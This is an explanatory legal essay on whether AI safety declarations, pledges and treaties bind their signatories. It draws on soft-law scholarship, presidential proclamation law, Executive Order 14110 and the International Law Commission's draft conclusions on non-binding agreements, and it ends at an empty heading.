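# Binding and Hortatory Declarations on AI Safety: What the Legal Distinction Predicts

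## What declarations, treaties and pledges are

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed public texts about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these texts are hortatory, meaning that they urge conduct without legally requiring it. A signatory that later does the opposite may look unreliable, but it has broken no law. The likely effects of signing depend partly on the kind of text.

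A joint declaration is a public statement by several states. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023. In the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible.

A treaty is an international agreement that its parties intend to be binding under international law, whatever they call it. For example, a party to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty breaks international law if it tests a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water.

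A company can also make a public promise about its own conduct that no law requires. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that in November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms for AI. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies and clarifies international law, is working on the distinction between treaties and other agreements between states. In *Presentation of the ongoing work by the ILC*, its special rapporteur, Forteau (2024), starts from the premise that treaties are only one kind of agreement. The Commission uses the term "non-legally binding international agreement" for the rest. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the drafting committee's definition: a written agreement between states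 or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law. The committee uses the word "participants" instead of "parties", which is a treaty term. It also left private entities out of the definition.

That last choice excludes company pledges and makes the Paris text of November 2026 hard to classify. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), lists the leaders of six countries, the heads of ten companies and several civil society groups as signatories of the same document. The title also varies, from a call on the Élysée's page, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), to a declaration on the Dutch government's page, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), to both on the page of the Prime Minister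 of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Many of these texts are about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the United Kingdom convened the first summit of governments on frontier models. The UK government (2023) said that a shared understanding of the risks was needed and that governments had to meet the largest challenges together. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it had also pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. The Paris signatories later gave the further reason that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

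The main texts so far are these:

- July 2023: voluntary commitments by leading AI companies at the White House
- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration
- May 2024: the Seoul Declaration, by governments, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by companies
- September 2024: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty, opens for signature
- February 2025: the Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI
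- February 2026: the New Delhi summit declaration
- September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence
- November 2026: the Paris Declaration, or Paris Call

### Binding, kept, effective, enforced

People who argue over whether such texts "work" often mean different things. A text is binding if it creates a legal duty, so that a breach is a legal wrong whether or not anyone can punish it. Compliance is conduct that matches the text's terms, for whatever reason. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the text. Enforcement means detecting a breach and imposing a consequence for it.

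Any of these can occur without the others. Take an invented rule: report every serious AI incident to a shared office within ten days.

Suppose the rule is in a treaty, and a party hides an incident, as it always has, without anyone finding out. The rule is binding, but it has not changed what the party does.

The same rule could also appear in a declaration with no legal force. Suppose one country that signs has reported its incidents within a week for years and continues to do so. It complies perfectly, but the declaration has changed nothing. A second country used to take six months to report and takes about three weeks after signing. It misses every deadline, even though the declaration has had a real effect on it. A third still takes six months, and the other participants respond by excluding it from a joint testing programme. The exclusion is political enforcement without a legal duty,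 and the country keeps reporting as late as before.

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. Even the record was doubtful, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. When the former Soviet states' economies collapsed, their pollution fell, which put them in full compliance with environmental treaties they had done nothing to carry out.

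A rule can affect behavior even when most people break it. Most drivers exceed speed limits, but when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. The old limit had therefore probably held some people back. But many of the fast drivers came from out of state, perhaps drawn by the new rule, so the effect is hard to measure even in a fairly good natural experiment. Usually there is no experiment, only a best guess about what would have happened otherwise. Raustiala concludes that evidence of compliance, taken alone, is "largely meaningless". This matters for AI pledges because a checklist of promises kept is the easiest evidence to collect.

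### Three scales

By the definition above, a text is either binding or not. But two binding texts can differ greatly in how useful they are to a lawyer. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales for describing the difference.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. An unconditional duty is the strongest form. A duty with an escape clause is weaker. The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A duty to "endeavour" to do something is weaker still, followed by a recommendation and, last, an express statement that the signatories intend no legal obligation.

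Precision is how specifically the wording defines what a signatory must do. It ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so general that nobody could tell whether a given act complies.

Delegation is how much authority the signatories give a third party to interpret the rules, carry them out or settle disputes. It ranges from courts with binding powers to political bargaining, with offices that only monitor and publish in between.

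The scales vary independently. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was moderately precise but expressly non-binding, and it delegated little.

Two invented clauses show why all three scales are useful. The first is from a treaty: "Each party shall endeavour to promote the safe development of advanced AI, with due regard to its national circumstances." The second is from a declaration that disclaims all legal force: "Each participant will send its safety test results to the expert panel within thirty days of a model's release, and the panel will publish the names of those that are late."

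| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | Binding in form, weak in content | Very low | None |
| Declaration clause | None | High | Moderate: monitoring and publicity |

Only the treaty clause is law, and it is nearly impossible to break. A government could openly breach the declaration clause on day thirty-one, but no other government could bring a legal claim over it. Abbott and colleagues are clear that under a non-binding text, states cannot assert legal claims or resort to legal remedies, though they can still make moral and political arguments and use political pressure. They leave open whether the difference matters much in practice, when no court is involved, but observe that states draft as if it does.

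None of the scales measures how demanding a rule is. An order to "drive slowly" may slow people down more than a speed limit of 55 if they were already driving at 50. The scales also don't measure compliance. Abbott and colleagues left it out because defining law partly by whether people obey it would make it impossible to ask whether they do.

### The quarrel over "soft law"

Texts like the declaration clause often go by the name of soft law. The name is convenient and a good many lawyers dislike it.

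One complaint about the term "soft law" is that it is a contradiction. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, quote the French jurist Prosper Weil, who held that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, notes that analysts apply the label, while negotiators rarely if ever use it for their own agreements. He also cites Richard Bilder's worry that the phrase devalues law. *Treaties and Soft Law Stories, A Reply to Raustiala* (2008), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, responds that if law requires coercive enforcement, "international law" is a contradiction too, because it rarely has the kind of enforcement that domestic law has. This response works only if being law means being enforced, and the hidden treaty breach described above suggests that it does not.

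A more practical complaint about the term "soft law" is that people use it for different things. Most writers mean non-binding texts. Some mean vague ones, which would make the vague treaty clause soft and the precise declaration clause hard. Guzman and Meyer mean non-binding rules that either shape how states read their binding duties or create expectations about future conduct, and they extend this to international court rulings as they affect states that were not parties to the case. Schott, in *Soft Law's Journey*, adds treaties such as the Pandemic Agreement, which is binding overall but full of provisions that only "encourage" and "urge". He cites Christine Chinkin, who calls the term a "misleading simplification".

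Forteau reports that the members of the International Law Commission agreed to work on practical questions and leave the theory of soft law alone. That seems wise for AI texts as well. "Non-binding" and "vague" are different criticisms, and critics should say which one they mean.

### Five predictions

The distinction between binding and hortatory texts suggests five predictions about a text that carries no legal duty.

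1. No court or state can enforce, as law, a text that nobody had authority, or consented, to make binding.
2. Signatories follow such a text mainly where following it is cheap or where they already intended to do what it asks.
3. The content of such a text moves with the political mood.
4. Such a text gains force only when some other law picks it up.
5. Making such a text binding costs participation or ambition.

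Only the prediction about enforcement follows from the law itself. It is nearly a restatement of what "non-binding" means, and it doesn't cover political consequences. The other predictions depend on assumptions about how governments and companies behave, which could be false.

The idea that states may comply with an agreement because it requires little change comes mostly from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering what they call the managerial school, which had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that most lapses come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or events beyond a state's control. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it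 switches to easier pieces, and states can likewise choose agreements that are easy to keep. Judging an agreement therefore requires knowing its depth, which is how far its members would have to depart from what they would have done anyway in order to comply.

Their model of a tariff treaty shows why depth should matter. Two states start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains from a mutual cut but gains more in the short run by cheating. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring it takes a longer punishment. A 5% cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

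Applying the model to non-binding texts requires a further assumption, because states can also retaliate over a broken political promise. Guzman and Meyer argue that breaking hard law harms a state more, through lost reputation and retaliation, than breaking soft law does. If they are right, non-binding texts can sustain only shallower promises. Extending the model to companies is more speculative, since it is about states that punish each other.

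The prediction about political mood also rests on the milder consequences of breaking a non-binding rule, which make it easier for a government to renounce the rule if it changes its mind. Guzman and Meyer count this as one of the attractions of non-binding rules when states are unsure whether a rule will suit them in the future. But states may still follow a rule they could easily renounce. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on ratifying it. The Reagan administration disowned any legal obligation under the treaty, yet both sides voluntarily kept to its limits for several years.

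The words "as such" in the Commission's definition leave room for borrowed force, and Fife says outright that a non-binding agreement can produce binding effects under a country's internal law. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, gives an example. In its 2011 principles on business and human rights, the United Nations asked companies to check their operations for abuses. Many companies were slow to respond, and France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 wrote parts of the idea into statute. The word "only" in the prediction is doubtful, because Abbott and colleagues think that non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what states do and what they expect of each other, and some of that may happen before any law reflects them.

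K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) points out that non-binding AI arrangements have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes it easier to bring in more participants. Raustiala writes that the states an agreement would require to change most are the least likely to join it. Making a demanding text legally binding would therefore probably lead some signatories to leave and others to stay only if the wording were softened, perhaps to the "encourage" and "urge" of the Pandemic Agreement. But a legal duty could also make states willing to promise more. In Guzman and Meyer's example, states sign extradition treaties because a legal duty gives each side more confidence that the other will deliver.

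## When a government proclamation binds and when it only urges

American law also reflects the prediction that nobody can enforce a text without authority behind it. In 1957 the staff of the House Government Operations Committee studied the written instruments that presidents use to govern and concluded that a president has power over individual citizens only where the Constitution or a statute grants it. Without such a grant, they wrote, a proclamation is "at best hortatory". The Congressional Research Service, which writes legal briefings for Congress, still relies on that passage. *Executive Orders and Proclamations* (Contrubis, 1999) quotes it as the most commonly cited description of these instruments, and *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) repeats it.

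The rule applies to private people. A president can command subordinates in the executive branch, so the same proclamation can bind civil servants while only advising the public. The committee staff observed that executive orders usually address officials and proclamations usually address the public. But Richards cites a Justice Department opinion from 2000 that a presidential directive's legal effect depends on its substance, whatever its style.

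### The king's proclamations

The idea is much older than the American presidency. James I of England issued proclamations against new buildings in and around London and against making starch from wheat, and the House of Commons complained. In September 1610 the king's ministers asked Sir Edward Coke, a chief justice, whether the king could prohibit these things by proclamation. Coke's account survives as the *Case of Proclamations*.

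The Lord Chancellor wanted the judges to back the king even without a precedent, since every precedent must have a first case. Without their support, he said, the king would be no more than the Duke of Venice. Coke asked for time to consult other judges. The king's solicitor then pointed out that Coke had passed sentence under the proclamation against building. Coke replied that indictments end with the words "against the laws and statutes", and that he had never heard one end "against the king's proclamation".

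Coke and three other judges resolved that English law consists of common law, statute and custom, and that a royal proclamation is none of these. The king therefore could not make a lawful act an offence without Parliament, but he could still "admonish his subjects that they keep the laws". According to Coke's report, if an act was already a crime, committing it after a royal warning made the crime worse.

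James disagreed with the judges and went on arguing that his proclamations had the force of statutes, according to the Federalist Society's *The Lasting Importance of the Case of Proclamations*. The judges' view outlasted him, and Falcon Chambers' *Defining the Prerogative* (2020) notes that British courts referred to the case repeatedly in Gina Miller's recent lawsuits against the government.

In 1793, George Washington proclaimed American neutrality in the war between England and France and announced that citizens who broke the law of nations would be prosecuted. Contrubis recounts that Washington found the proclamation hard to enforce and turned to Congress, which passed the Neutrality Act of 1794 to give the government the power to prosecute.

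### A three-step test

The rule can be turned into three questions about any official text:

1. Does the author have authority over the people the text addresses?
2. Is the wording a command?
3. Does any law treat disobedience as a wrong?

The last question is about what the law provides, not the chance of getting caught. If the law treats those who obey and those who don't exactly the same way, it is hard to see what the duty could be.

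One document can give different answers for different addressees, so the test works best on single passages.

| Passage | Authority? | Command? | Disobedience a legal wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving proclamation, to the public | No | No | No |
| Emancipation Proclamation, orders to federal forces | Yes, as commander-in-chief | Yes | Yes |
| Emancipation Proclamation, advice to freed people | Doubtful | No | No |
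| Entry ban of 2017, to officials and foreign travellers | Yes, by statute | Yes | Yes |

Presidents use Thanksgiving proclamations to encourage Americans to gather and give thanks, but nobody is legally required to do so. A statute, rather than the proclamation, gives federal employees the day off. In 1939 Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed the holiday a week earlier than usual to lengthen the Christmas shopping season, and more than a dozen states kept the old date. Congress settled the date by law in 1941.

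The Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 contains both orders and advice. Abraham Lincoln ordered that enslaved people in the rebelling areas be free and that the army and navy maintain their freedom. He only recommended that the freed people "labor faithfully for reasonable wages". Lincoln claimed in *The Emancipation Proclamation* that the order was "warranted by the Constitution, upon military necessity". He could certainly command the army, but it was disputed whether a president's war powers could also end slaveholders' claims under state law. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 before the Supreme Court had to decide. Duke University Libraries' *The Emancipation Proclamation (1863)* stresses that carrying out the order depended on Union victories, so even the part with the strongest legal basis had little effect where the army had not yet arrived.

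The entry ban is the simplest case of a binding proclamation. In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry by nationals of several countries, under a statute that lets a president "by proclamation" suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to national interests. The Supreme Court upheld the ban five to four in 2018, holding that the president had lawfully used the broad discretion the statute granted (SCOTUSblog, *Trump v. Hawaii*). The Court wrote that the statute "exudes deference" to the president (quoted in Lawfare).

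Trump had issued two earlier versions of the ban as executive orders, and Richards notes that the Court did not comment on the change of form. Form can still matter, because Congress can make a particular instrument a condition of using a power, as it did here with the words "by proclamation".

### Commands without authority

A text can be a clear command, with officials ready to carry it out, and still not bind because its issuer lacked the authority to give it. The classic American example is from 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman faced a national steel strike and ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on the general powers of the presidency and named no statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Contrubis explains that in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in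 labour disputes and had rejected it.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case became the standard way of judging presidential authority. A president is strongest when acting with the authorisation of Congress and weakest when acting against its will. If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where authority is uncertain and can be hard to determine in advance.

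The tariff ruling of February 2026 is a recent example. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports, including at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The government conceded that presidents have no inherent power to set tariffs in peacetime and relied entirely on a 1977 emergency statute that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the government based its case on those two words, which have sixteen others between them in the statute. Six justices agreed on the result.

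Importers had still been paying the tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against the government but paused their own rulings, which left the tariffs in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A text without legal authority can thus cost people a great deal of money while the courts consider it. The prediction about enforcement therefore means only that nobody can *lawfully* enforce such a text, and officials may do so anyway until a court stops them.

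The statute behind the 2017 entry ban also has limits. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump proclaimed an "invasion" at the southern border, suspended entry there, and barred people who crossed anyway from claiming asylum. In *Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services v. Mullin*, the plaintiffs challenged the new procedures for removing people already in the country, but not the suspension of entry. A federal appeals court held in April 2026 that the power to suspend entry does not include a power to replace the removal procedures that Congress wrote. Under this ruling, the suspension of entry remains valid, but the new removal procedures are unlawful.

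Macagnone (2026), in *Trump's 'invasion' asylum ban to face justices*, reports that the Supreme Court agreed on 13 November 2026 to review that ruling and will probably decide by the end of June 2027. The asylum ban stays in place in the meantime.

### Guidance that binds in practice

Much of what governments publish falls between a command and a ceremonial appeal. Agencies issue notices, guidance and policy statements to explain how they read the law or what they plan to do. A non-binding notice does not itself change anyone's legal duties.

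American administrative law distinguishes such notices from legislative rules. To make a legislative rule, an agency needs power from Congress. It usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to the important ones before it issues the final text, which then binds the public much as a statute does. An agency can issue a policy statement or an interpretation of existing law without any of this, but it can't then treat the document as law. To penalise a company, it has to point to the statute or a legislative rule and defend its reading.

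An agency may be tempted to write a rule and call it guidance, because this can save years of work. The federal appeals court in Washington addressed this practice in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). Under the Clean Air Act, large polluters need operating permits, which state authorities issue and the Environmental Protection Agency can block. An existing rule required permits to include regular monitoring where the underlying pollution standard had none. In 1998 the agency issued guidance telling state authorities to also review standards that already had some monitoring, and to require more if it seemed inadequate. Power companies and industry groups sued.

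The agency answered that the document was only guidance, and pointed to a closing paragraph that disclaimed any legal effect. The court disagreed. It said that apart from that paragraph, the document read "like a ukase", a tsar's decree. Agency staff treated it as controlling, and state authorities were using it to insist on new monitoring. A company that needs a permit can't safely ignore advice from the office that can block it. The court set the guidance aside because the agency had in effect made a rule without following the required procedure.

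The court struck down the guidance because the agency was using it *as if* it created duties. The court did not enforce the guidance against anyone, so the case does not show that guidance becomes binding if everyone obeys it. The companies had been under real pressure, but that pressure had no valid legal basis. In the asylum case, the Department of Homeland Security put the new removal procedures into effect through three emails, a memorandum and training materials, and the appeals court held that guidance unlawful as well.

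A recommendation about AI is much harder for a company to ignore when it comes from an office that can withhold a permit, a contract or a licence than when it comes from an office with no hold over the company, even if the wording and legal status are the same. This makes a voluntary text between a government and companies, such as the White House Accord of 2026, a more complicated case than a Thanksgiving proclamation.

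### One AI order, several kinds of sentence

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* is a good AI example for applying the test because it contains both duties and appeals. He signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration.

Section 4.2 is about reporting. Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The companies had to report on:

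- their training plans and the security around them
- who held the model weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how the holders protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm

Until the department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too.

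The authority for this came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden could command the Secretary as a subordinate, and the Secretary could use the statute to command the companies. The statute makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to supply required information. So the passage meets all three steps if the statute covers this kind of reporting, which some critics denied. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. After the tariff decision, a government defending a similar use of an old statute would have reason to worry that it would lose.

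In the opening of the order, by contrast, Biden wrote that using AI well "demands a society-wide effort", including the private sector, universities and civil society, but a university that made no effort broke no law. He also set out eight principles, among them that AI must be safe and secure and that employers should not use it in ways that worsen job quality. These were only appeals to companies. They had slightly more force for federal agencies, because Biden told the agencies to adhere to them "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". That is a command to subordinates, but it leaves them so much discretion that a breach would be hard to identify.

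Biden's choice of verbs also followed the limits of his authority. He told ordinary departments that they "shall" assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, but said that independent regulatory agencies "are encouraged, as they deem appropriate" to contribute. The wording was most likely softer because Biden had less power over these agencies, whose heads presidents at the time could not freely dismiss.

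Some passages are harder to classify. Biden had officials draw up a framework to encourage suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Suppliers had no legal duty to follow it, but agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that did. A supplier that refused to screen could therefore lose a large part of its customers. Officials were also to incorporate a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, into guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and then take steps to make those guidelines mandatory. In both cases, a non-binding text was meant to serve as the basis for stronger requirements.

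### Where the comparison with summits breaks down

At first sight, the Bletchley Declaration resembles a Thanksgiving proclamation. None of its signatories has authority over the others. They "affirm" that AI should be safe, but a signatory that fails to act on this breaks no law.

The 1963 test ban treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union because both had consented to it, although neither could command the other and no world legislature had given either such authority. States have no superior, so in international law consent creates binding duties, as delegated power does at home. This is a serious objection to applying the domestic rule to AI declarations. Between states, the first question has to change from whether the issuer had authority to whether each state agreed to take on a legal duty.

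Truman clearly meant his steel order as a command, but his intention could not give him legal power he lacked. Governments at a summit, by contrast, can bind themselves by agreement, subject to any approval they need at home. If they sign a non-binding declaration instead, at least some of them probably did not want a duty. Criticising Bletchley as "just a proclamation" therefore misses the point a little, because the governments that signed it chose not to use a power that a president often lacks.

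A disclaimer of legal obligation should carry much more weight in a summit text than the agency's disclaimer did in *Appalachian Power*. The court could look past that disclaimer because the agency had real power over permits and was using it. Whether a summit text binds depends on consent, and a sentence denying any legal obligation is evidence about consent.

Proclamations and treaties also differ in whom they bind. An entry ban can bind travellers who never agreed to it, while a treaty normally binds only the states that join. A binding AI treaty would often need national legislation before it imposed a duty on a company, whereas a president or parliament with the right authority can impose one directly.

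The domestic rule that form does not create duty also applies to international declarations. A solemn title, a signing ceremony and the presence of heads of government can't replace legal authority at home or consent abroad. A modest title doesn't rule out a duty either, since the entry ban was issued as a proclamation and was still binding. It is better to check what power or consent supports a particular sentence than to argue about the document's title.

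This rule is enough for the prediction about enforcement, since without authority or consent there is no duty for a court to enforce. But it doesn't cover other questions, such as whether people follow advice only when doing so is easy. Many states moved Thanksgiving to follow Roosevelt's proclamation, though they didn't have to.

The prediction that non-binding texts shift with politics looks weaker after Executive Order 14110. The order's reporting duty was binding, but it ended on the same day as the order's non-binding appeals. Richards points out that presidents can generally revoke their predecessors' orders, and that Congress can make an order's terms more durable by writing them into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. How long a text lasts depends heavily on who can repeal it, so a non-binding declaration that thirty governments must agree to change could well outlast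 a binding order that one person can cancel.

The historical cases give more support to the prediction that a declaration gains force only by borrowing it from other law. Washington's neutrality proclamation needed the act of 1794, and Coke's judges allowed a royal warning to aggravate an existing crime. But the air pollution guidance changed what companies had to do before any law adopted it, which counts against the word "only". We can't use domestic proclamations to test whether binding form reduces participation, because a president can issue one without anyone else's signature.

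## How international law tells a treaty from a political declaration

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rules states follow when they make treaties. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whether it consists of one document or several and "whatever its particular designation". Protocols, charters, minutes and memoranda can therefore all be treaties.

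Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this basic rule *pacta sunt servanda*. A party can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach. A party that breaches a treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the injured party may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a duty it owes to the offender.

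Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, often with its parliament's approval. Until then, a state that has signed need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

The most important words in the definition are "governed by international law", which the lawyers who drafted it understood to cover the intention to create legal duties. Two governments can sign a detailed written bargain and fully intend to keep it without making a treaty, if they meant the promise to be only political. Between states, the first question is about this intention, rather than about authority as in the domestic three-step test.

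### Minutes that bound and a "Convention" that did not

In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. Qatar and Bahrain had long disputed some islands and other territory. According to the minutes, the Saudi king would keep mediating until the following May, after which the two could take the matter to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister protested that he had signed only a record of a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have bound the country on territorial matters by his signature alone.

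The Court held in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) that the minutes were a treaty because the ministers had listed commitments that their governments accepted, not just recorded a discussion. It saw no need to ask what the Bahraini minister had privately intended. "Intention" here means roughly what a reasonable reader would gather from the text and the circumstances. If private intentions counted, a government could escape almost any agreement by claiming that it never meant to be bound, which nobody could check.

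In 1974, Gabon and Equatorial Guinea signed a "Convention" in Bata delimiting their land and sea frontiers. Gabon later relied on it in a dispute over the boundary and three small islands. In the International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), fourteen of the fifteen judges found that it was not a treaty with the force of law. The judge Gabon had chosen for the case dissented.

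The International Court of Justice found signs in the document's wording that the two states may have meant to be bound. But it doubted that they had meant to settle the boundary for good, and the evidence about how they drew up the text was limited and contradictory. Their later conduct was more telling. Neither state ever put the document into effect, and they went on negotiating for decades, which suggests they had not already agreed on a binding frontier.

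The Court gave later conduct much more weight in the Bata case than in the Qatari one, possibly because half a century of conduct had followed the Bata text, while Qatar went to court within seven months of the minutes. Several members of the International Law Commission also warned against reading too much into the Bata ruling, because the main question was whether the text was a treaty or only a draft of one. Nobody had presented it as a finished political declaration.

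"Memorandum of understanding" is a common title for a non-binding text, but in *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017) the Court held that one such memorandum was a treaty. In that 2009 memorandum, the two states agreed not to object to each other's submissions to the UN commission on the continental shelf. The text had a clause on its entry into force. Kenya registered it with the United Nations, as states do with treaties, and Somalia took almost five years to protest.

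The best-known ruling on a text called a declaration found that it was not legally binding. In 2002 China and the members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. When the Philippines later brought an arbitration against China, China argued that the declaration obliged both countries to settle their disputes by negotiation alone. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2015. Although the declaration looked much like a treaty, since foreign ministers had signed it and its text used the word "Parties", the signatories mostly reaffirmed duties they already had or left themselves free to explore cooperation, and officials had described it as a political document.

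Governments know about such cases, and many have drafting habits meant to prevent confusion. British officials, for instance, choose between pairs of words roughly like these:

| In a treaty | In a non-binding memorandum |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree | decide, accept |
| parties | participants |
| enter into force | come into effect |
| article | paragraph |

Wording is only evidence of intention, and not every government follows British drafting practice. The United States has at times treated a memorandum as binding when Britain regarded it as political.

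### The Commission's five draft conclusions

The International Law Commission is now drafting guidance based on this practice. Its special rapporteur, Forteau, proposed six draft conclusions, which the members condensed into five. The Commission adopted its report for the year on 30 July 2026. In *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member during the session, presents the provisionally adopted wording alongside the original proposals.

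According to draft conclusion 1, the purpose is to provide "elements of clarification" about non-legally binding international agreements. Forteau had also wanted to state that the work does not affect the binding force of treaties. Members from the United Kingdom and Romania objected that stating something so obvious might suggest the Commission doubted it, and the drafting committee removed the statement.

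Draft conclusion 2 does not affect the rules and procedures that states and international organisations already follow when they draft and adopt such texts, so a foreign ministry can keep its own manual.

Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-binding agreement using the words "as such", which mean roughly "by its own force". The participants remain subject to the rest of international law, and they can restate existing duties without creating new ones. Fife adds that Forteau wanted to cover documents containing commitments, not every political text. The definition extends to agreements made by ministries, agencies, regions and cities, many of which sign such texts with foreign counterparts without specific legal power to do so.

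Draft conclusion 4 sets out how to decide whether an agreement is binding, in four steps:

1. The answer depends on the participants' intention. Without an intention to be legally bound, the agreement is not binding.
2. The participants may state their intention expressly.
3. If they don't, a reader can establish it from other elements, which "are assessed as a whole".
4. Each agreement needs its own assessment.

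Forteau had written "in the absence of any intention", and the drafters changed "any" to "an" to make clear that they meant a single, common intention. Under the new wording, if one government intended a treaty and the other a political statement, they had no common intention, and the text would seem to bind neither. But *Qatar v. Bahrain* shows that a court may find a common intention in the text even if one side sincerely denies it. Two members also raised the problem of "evolving intent", where participants come to see their text differently over time.

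No single element is enough to make a document a treaty, because the elements are assessed together. The wording, the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct may support different conclusions, as they did with the Bata document. The title alone does not determine a document's legal status, and Fife cites *Somalia v. Kenya* as the example.

Under draft conclusion 5, an express clause saying that an agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. Forteau originally wrote "sufficient" and meant the conclusion to cover clauses stating that a text *is* binding as well. After comments from states and most Commission members, the drafters limited it to clauses saying that a text is not binding and added "normally".

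They did so because the rest of an agreement can contradict the clause. Suppose two governments write that their text creates no legal obligations, but also that either may take a breach to an international court. It is hard to see what the court would rule on if there were no obligations. Members also worried that participants might treat the clause as permission to do whatever they wanted, and noted that non-lawyers often draft these agreements.

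Drafters can also deliberately combine binding and non-binding provisions in one text. The Commission's rapporteur on piracy pointed to two codes of conduct, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code, each expressly non-binding except for one provision. Forteau had written that a single binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but he promised to address these examples in the commentary.

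Some members thought that a clause declaring a text non-binding should create a presumption, which anyone claiming the text was binding would have to rebut. Others replied that presumptions don't fit with weighing everything together. The commentary is to explain that the clause carries great weight without creating a presumption. Leaving out the clause does not make a text binding. The two views may differ little in practice, because a clear disclaimer that nothing else in the text contradicts should settle the matter under either.

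The list of indicators is still missing. It should come in 2027, and Santalova expects it to be non-exhaustive and non-prescriptive. Forteau also plans draft conclusions on the legal implications of non-binding agreements, which Santalova thinks will probably be the most controversial part. The Commission may also revisit the wording about purpose. States began debating the Commission's report on 26 October 2026, according to the UN General Assembly Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*.

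The finished conclusions will not bind states either. In *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025) counted nineteen states that wanted the work to take the form of draft conclusions and four that preferred guidelines. Israel rejected both and wanted only a report. Malaysia opposed even a list of model clauses, because standard wording could limit states' flexibility.

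### A "political" note that amended a treaty

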